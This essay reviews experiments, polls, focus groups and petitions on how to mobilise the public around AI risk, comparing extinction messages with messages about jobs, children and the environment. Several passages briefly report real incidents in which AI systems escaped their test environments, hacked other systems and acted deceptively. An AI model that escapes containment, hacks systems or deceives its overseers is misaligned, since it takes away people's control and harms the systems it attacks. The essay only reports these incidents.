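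The researchers' own results suggest that people do not have to feel personally threatened for a message to work. Messages about jobs did especially well among people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired, and messages about children came second among people without children. The researchers plausibly suggest that older people worry about their families, but that is concern for others rather than a perceived threat to themselves.

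Polls show a similar pattern. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that in March 2026, 79% of Americans were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer job opportunities, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to it within a year. The one-year limit in the second question probably explains part of the gap.

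In a survey reported in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), US voters supported penalties for a remote danger about as often as for a familiar one. 70% wanted major financial penalties for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Similar support for penalties does not show that the two dangers would mobilise people equally.

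The best experimental test of whether personal connection matters comes from Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), though it involves neither jobs nor extinction. In *The As-If Machine*, they built a system that helps people write stories about themselves living through a policy failure. A participant answers questions about their life, and the system writes an opening based on the answers. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

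The researchers ran two preregistered experiments. In one, with 1,007 participants, the treatment group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, the treatment group used it to write about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment also had two comparison groups, one that read an expert's story on the subject and one that used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

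| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing the stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes toward satellite policy much more than attitudes toward science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science experiment, attitudes hardly changed except among people who knew little about the subject. But the researchers measured attitudes with different questions in the two experiments, so the comparison is not exact.

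Personal stories also had drawbacks. Some participants became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. In the satellite experiment, participants complained most often that the story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about extinction would presumably be even harder to believe.

These results partly support Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation, since making a remote risk feel personal can increase support for a policy. They also weaken the case for abandoning the subject of extinction. If extinction feels too remote, a campaign could try to make it feel more immediate as an alternative to talking about jobs. Many people know little about extinction risk, so their attitudes may be as open to change as those about satellites. Researchers would have to test this with an AI scenario and measure attitudes some weeks later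 as well as right after the writing.

### A real incident in the Engagious focus groups

Focus groups suggest that a precedent may matter more than a personal connection. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants continuously adjust a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing, so researchers can see which sentences improve or worsen their reaction.

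In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident, and participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as far-fetched. Most had not heard of it, and many were horrified.

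The incident gave participants an example of something they had previously thought belonged in films, although it had not harmed them and so gave them no personal connection. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that an AI takeover is hard to accept because it has no precedent, and their message test took place nine months before these focus groups began. Existential risk might score higher in a similar test now, at least if the messages mentioned the incident.

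Participants in the July round supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- Tests of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy.
- Mandatory reporting of worrying incidents by AI laboratories.
- A "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis.
- Stronger export controls on AI chips.
- Freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- More say for citizens over data centres.

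Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted these measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or government to enforce them badly. One woman asked who would regulate the regulators. A campaign might therefore gain more from explaining how enforcement would work than from making this audience more afraid. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

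Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigns mobilise people around jobs and children first, in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory safety testing and independent audits, which would also help catch systems that are more dangerous. They acknowledge that it could instead lead only to age limits for chatbots. Similarly, concern about jobs could lead only to a law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI, which 76% of voters supported in Toscano and Stone's survey but which would do nothing to keep AI under control. If people who do not fear catastrophe already support a kill switch, campaigners could ask for one directly.

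Focus groups are good at showing how people reason, which words they misunderstand and which objections they raise, but they cannot show how common a view is among the public. Participants also influence one another, and Engagious does not say how many took part. The two rounds cannot establish that the Hugging Face story caused the change, because Engagious altered other parts of the script too. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising.

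Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face incident, then catastrophe, and ending with the proposed rules. It did not compare this order with any other. A randomised experiment could give one group the whole sequence, a second group the same script without the incident, and a third group only the current problems and the rules. It could then measure how many people in each group supported the rules and how many signed a petition for them.

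## Experiments that measure petition signing and other action

It takes little effort to agree with a policy in a survey or to promise to act on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether they would sign a petition about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they would. At the end of the survey, these people could follow a link to their chosen petition on Change.org, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes.

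This gap matters more because campaigners can't assume that the messages that change opinions most will also produce the most action. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, researchers used AI chatbots to try to change participants' attitudes and behaviour. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour.

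Few experiments on warnings about AI have measured action. Most of the evidence comes from a British trial that included extinction among several harms and from the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, which did not cover extinction. Hoes and Gilardi asked about signing a petition but did not report the answers in their article. The climate experiments that measured effort had mixed results.

### Social Change Lab's trial in Britain

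In a preregistered trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

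These figures come from a secondary account, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, not from Social Change Lab's own report. The post's author, a technology entrepreneur, uses the trial to argue that campaigns should stop opening with extinction. The post does not explain how the index is scaled, mention a control group, or give the share who signed in each group.

In an earlier funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors can back projects, Social Change Lab described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. It planned to divide about 1,600 people in each of Britain and the United States among eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risks. Researchers would then measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. Social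 Change Lab did not specify in the proposal whether one of the conditions would be a control group. The British trial had about twice the planned number of participants.

### What a score of 14 could mean

The top score is exactly 100, so the researchers probably set the most mobilising harm to 100 and expressed the others as a share of it, though it is unclear what underlying measure they used. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

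The score is probably based on the increase over some baseline, such as a control group, rather than on the average answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, average answers would give extinction a score of 14 only if nearly everyone who read about the environment gave the highest answer and nearly everyone who read about extinction gave the lowest. Suppose instead that the baseline is 4.0, people who read about the environment average 4.5 and people who read about extinction average 4.07. Extinction then scores 0.07 / 0.5 = 14%. But it would also score 14 if the two increases were 0.05 and 0.007 points, in which case neither text had a useful effect.

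If the trial kept the eight planned conditions, each had about 430 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.13 standard deviations for a difference between two groups. If the environmental text raised willingness by 0.2 standard deviations, an ordinary effect for a short message, the job text would have raised it by about 0.12 and the extinction text by about 0.03. Chance could explain the gap between the environmental and job texts, but probably not the gap between the environmental and extinction texts.

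The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that extinction did worse than the top harm than for the order of the harms in between. Extinction also came last in the American message ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, which used different texts and a different method, so its low position is probably not due to one particular set of texts. Neither result shows that an extinction message is worse than no message.

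Signing rates for each group would be the most valuable result, because signing a petition is an action and everyone apparently had the same petition to sign. The figure of "over a quarter" covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show which harm moved people to sign. If 26% signed on average, groups of 430 would be large enough to detect differences of about six percentage points or more. People who read about environmental harm might have signed far more often than those who read about extinction, in line with the index, or all the groups might have signed at about the same rate. If the rates were similar, the index would have measured a difference in what people said but not in what they did.

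### Anger, timing and concern for others

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab found that three things move people from concern to action: anger, a sense that the harm is happening now, and concern for other people, especially those they feel responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The finding about anger is consistent with a June 2025 article that Social Change Lab wrote for Waging Nonviolence, which named anger as a key ingredient of successful movements. But as in Roniger's experiment, the researchers randomized only what people read, not how they felt, so people who already resented technology companies may have been both angrier and readier to sign.

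Anger could still help to explain the low score for extinction. A data centre that raises electricity bills has an owner and beneficiaries whom readers can blame, whereas many extinction messages describe an accident that nobody wants. But an extinction message could just as easily stress that named companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives and that nobody voted for it. No published test appears to have compared extinction messages meant to provoke anger with ones meant to provoke fear.

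In other reports of Social Change Lab's research, the most alarming danger was military AI. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) also reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that it is the most likely to prompt protest. That inference is doubtful, because the danger that alarms people most may not be the one they are readiest to act on. Both reports date from early 2026 and may describe the same study as the trial, in which environmental harms scored highest for willingness to act.

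The news also affected participants' open-ended answers. Anger about child safety surged during the week when a scandal peaked over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make sexualised images of others. A trial a few months later, after the incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments, might have produced a different ranking.

### Political messages and petitions in three countries

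Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why politicians rarely campaign on AI although many voters worry about it. They ran their preregistered experiment in October and early November 2024 on samples that represented each country's adults by age, gender and region. Participants read one of three invented statements by a politician or, in the control group, none:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
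- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid it more attention than most people pay to a political speech. They then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. Finally, they could sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements, or sign none. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

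| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Is willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The statements changed opinions in the expected directions but did not make people more willing to act on those opinions. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by almost seven points but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. The balanced statement also raised support for intervention, but it lowered willingness to sign.

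The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because only the two statements that included good news about AI reduced willingness to sign. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a warning, had no significant effect. Judging by the precision of the other two estimates, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two points in either direction. The evidence for a reduction is also weaker for the optimistic statement than for the balanced one. Correcting for three comparisons would raise the p-value from 0.017 to 0.051 for the optimistic statement and from 0.005 to 0.015 for the balanced one.

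### Why some of the messages reduced willingness to sign

Battiston and colleagues attribute the fall in willingness to sign to uncertainty. Before showing participants the statements, they had asked them how AI and automation would affect jobs, and 30% did not know. The fall came mainly from people like these, who had no settled view. Participants who had a view tended to hold it less firmly after reading a statement that contradicted it, and optimists moved towards the balanced petition or declined to sign. On most political issues, a party can gather supporters by taking a strong position. Battiston and colleagues argue that AI is different because nobody knows who will gain and who will lose, so a strong statement moves people towards the middle, where they have less reason to sign anything.

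The statements may also have made a petition seem unnecessary, because each ended with a politician promising to act. This could explain the fall after the balanced statement, but the pessimistic statement also contained a promise and had no such effect. Testing this explanation would require a version without the promise.

The researchers could not trace a signature on Change.org back to the statement the person had read, so the real signatures cannot be used to compare the statements. They had wanted to offer the link as soon as people chose a petition, but the polling company did not allow it. Their results for each statement therefore measure stated willingness to sign, which the 3% figure shows is a poor guide to how many people will sign.

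In the control group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Of the real signatures across the whole sample, which show who followed through, 52% went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. In a later survey, participants associated the balanced petition with anger and fear less than the other two. This is some evidence against the idea that people act on AI only when they are angry, though angry people may still sign a calm petition.

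About two months after the experiment, 2,991 of that survey's participants answered again, and the statements no longer made a detectable difference to their policy preferences. The smaller sample could have missed an effect half as large as the original, and an American election and the collapse of Germany's government had happened in the meantime. Even so, a single political message about AI evidently has little lasting effect.

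None of the statements mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the experiment cannot show whether an extinction message would raise or lower willingness to sign. It does not test hope appeals either, because the optimistic statement praised AI's benefits without describing a danger. It does correct the claim in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* that no representative study in the United States has tested what causes people to mobilise over AI, since 3,979 of the participants here were American.

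### The case for opening with concrete harms

The dispute over these results is about strategy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that companies can lobby to delay, weaken or repeal safeguards at every stage, and that they have most influence over laws few voters follow. In its view, an organised public is one of the few things that can stop them, because politicians cannot ignore an issue that decides elections. The paper argues that warnings about extinction do not mobilise the public, so campaigns should open with harms that do, such as environmental damage and danger to children. Experts should then use the resulting pressure to secure well-drafted rules.

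The post's main precedent is the British campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content. At first, coverage treated her death as a story about children and social media. After a coroner found that online content had contributed to it, attention moved to how companies design their platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed gave a regulator wide powers over platforms, and ministers have since moved to extend it to AI chatbots. The Act remains in place despite a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures, which the post attributes to cross-party public support for child safety.

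This is a good example of a law growing beyond the case that prompted it, but every extension still concerns harm to people who use online services or appear in images on them. The example doesn't show that such a law can grow to cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The post itself calls the overlap between the two kinds of rules its least proven claim. It expresses the same hope as Trippenbach and colleagues, that rules such as mandatory testing would serve both purposes.

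### A march in London and a petition in Pennsylvania

The same post argues that the trial's finding also shows in how people behave outside the trial, and it compares a protest with a petition. In February 2026, PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, held what it calls the largest AI safety protest to date, with 300 participants in London. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead.

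The comparison is weak evidence. Signing a petition takes a minute, while joining a march takes most of a day, so a petition will usually attract more people even if they care less. Residents of one town were also trying to stop a single decision that a local authority could block, and they had a good chance of success. Few people in London could have expected a march to pause AI development worldwide. The post also chose a successful petition from the efforts of more than 800 local groups.

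The march was also about issues other than extinction. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. According to Transformer, participants often mentioned data centres and water use, and some speakers talked about corporate power or other effects of AI. If environmental concerns mobilise people so much better than extinction, they should have helped draw people to this march as well.

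Comparing one petition with another gives a different result. The 2023 pause letter has more than 17 times as many signatures as the Pennsylvania petition, but this comparison is no fairer, because the letter was open to the whole world and the petition probably drew a much larger share of the people it concerned. Hundreds of public figures, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, supported the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Famous signatories attract others, so its signature total would not isolate the effect of the message either.

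Crowd size is also an uncertain measure of influence. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* compares AI protests with those against genetically modified crops and observes that both received far more media coverage than their numbers would suggest. The London march was much larger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which drew only a few dozen people. Growth from such a low base is little help in predicting a movement's eventual size, but it is a reason not to treat 300 as the maximum.

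A second London march, called for 5 December 2026, is closer to the approach the post recommends. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* opens with misinformation, surveillance, environmental damage and data centres. A larger crowd than in February would not show that these themes attracted more people, because the organisers have also had most of a year to recruit supporters and public concern about AI has grown.

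### Whether pressure over jobs or data centres leads to rules on catastrophic risk

Other writers doubt that campaigners could direct a popular movement once they had built it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that AI safety advocates are summoning forces they cannot control. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post by PauseAI, similarly argues that once a broad campaign has gathered political will, other groups can use it for their own ends. The commenter's example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, a US agency that was meant to protect the public from powerful railway companies but may have ended up helping them suppress competition.

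*AI populism's warning shots* describes politicians already doing something like this. Because nobody knows how fast AI will advance, people can use it to justify almost any policy they already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders treats AI as a new reason for public health insurance or a tax on billionaires, and the Pentagon treats it as a reason to control private companies. These policies might be good, but none of them would require a developer to test a model before releasing it.

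The choice of demand probably matters as much as the choice of harm. People who oppose a data centre because of its water use get what they want if the company builds it elsewhere, and they then have no further reason to campaign for safety testing. Worry about a harm also does not automatically lead people to support the particular rule that campaigners want. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement greatly increased concern about job losses but raised support for regulation no more than the optimistic one did.

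Some campaigns try to avoid this problem by attaching a far-reaching demand to a concrete event. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the European Union's institutions, opens with an AI system from Meta hacking a real company. It then mentions stolen information and wrongful arrests, and asks for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI until developers can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. Anyone who signs endorses a rule on dangerous systems, whatever first caught their attention.

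Petitions of this kind could help settle the dispute. A campaign could randomly show each visitor one of several openings, about extinction, a recent incident, jobs or a local data centre. Each opening would be followed by the same demand for safety testing, and the campaign would count the signatures for each. It could then invite everyone who signed to contact a representative, to see whether the opening that collects the most signatures also attracts the most committed people. Social Change Lab's results for petition signing by group would already partly answer this.

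### What persuades legislators

Legislators may not respond to the arguments that work best on the public. With a staff of three, the British campaign group ControlAI used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. In a private meeting, a campaigner can explain how an AI system might escape control and answer objections, which a one-sentence message cannot do. A legislator may also see dangers to the whole country as part of the job, unlike a voter who has never had to think about national security.

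This record is not an experiment, so nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have signed up after a meeting about jobs or child safety. Declaring support publicly also requires little of a politician, much as answering a survey requires little of a voter. Britain's proposed AI bill has stalled despite such support.

Advocates who worked directly with governments have had larger successes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order and the recruitment of leading technical staff to Britain's AI Security Institute, among other results. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Supporters of a mass movement say that a safeguard a new president can cancel so easily needs backing from voters. California, New York and Illinois have since passed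 laws on catastrophic risk without pressure from a mass movement, although none requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model.
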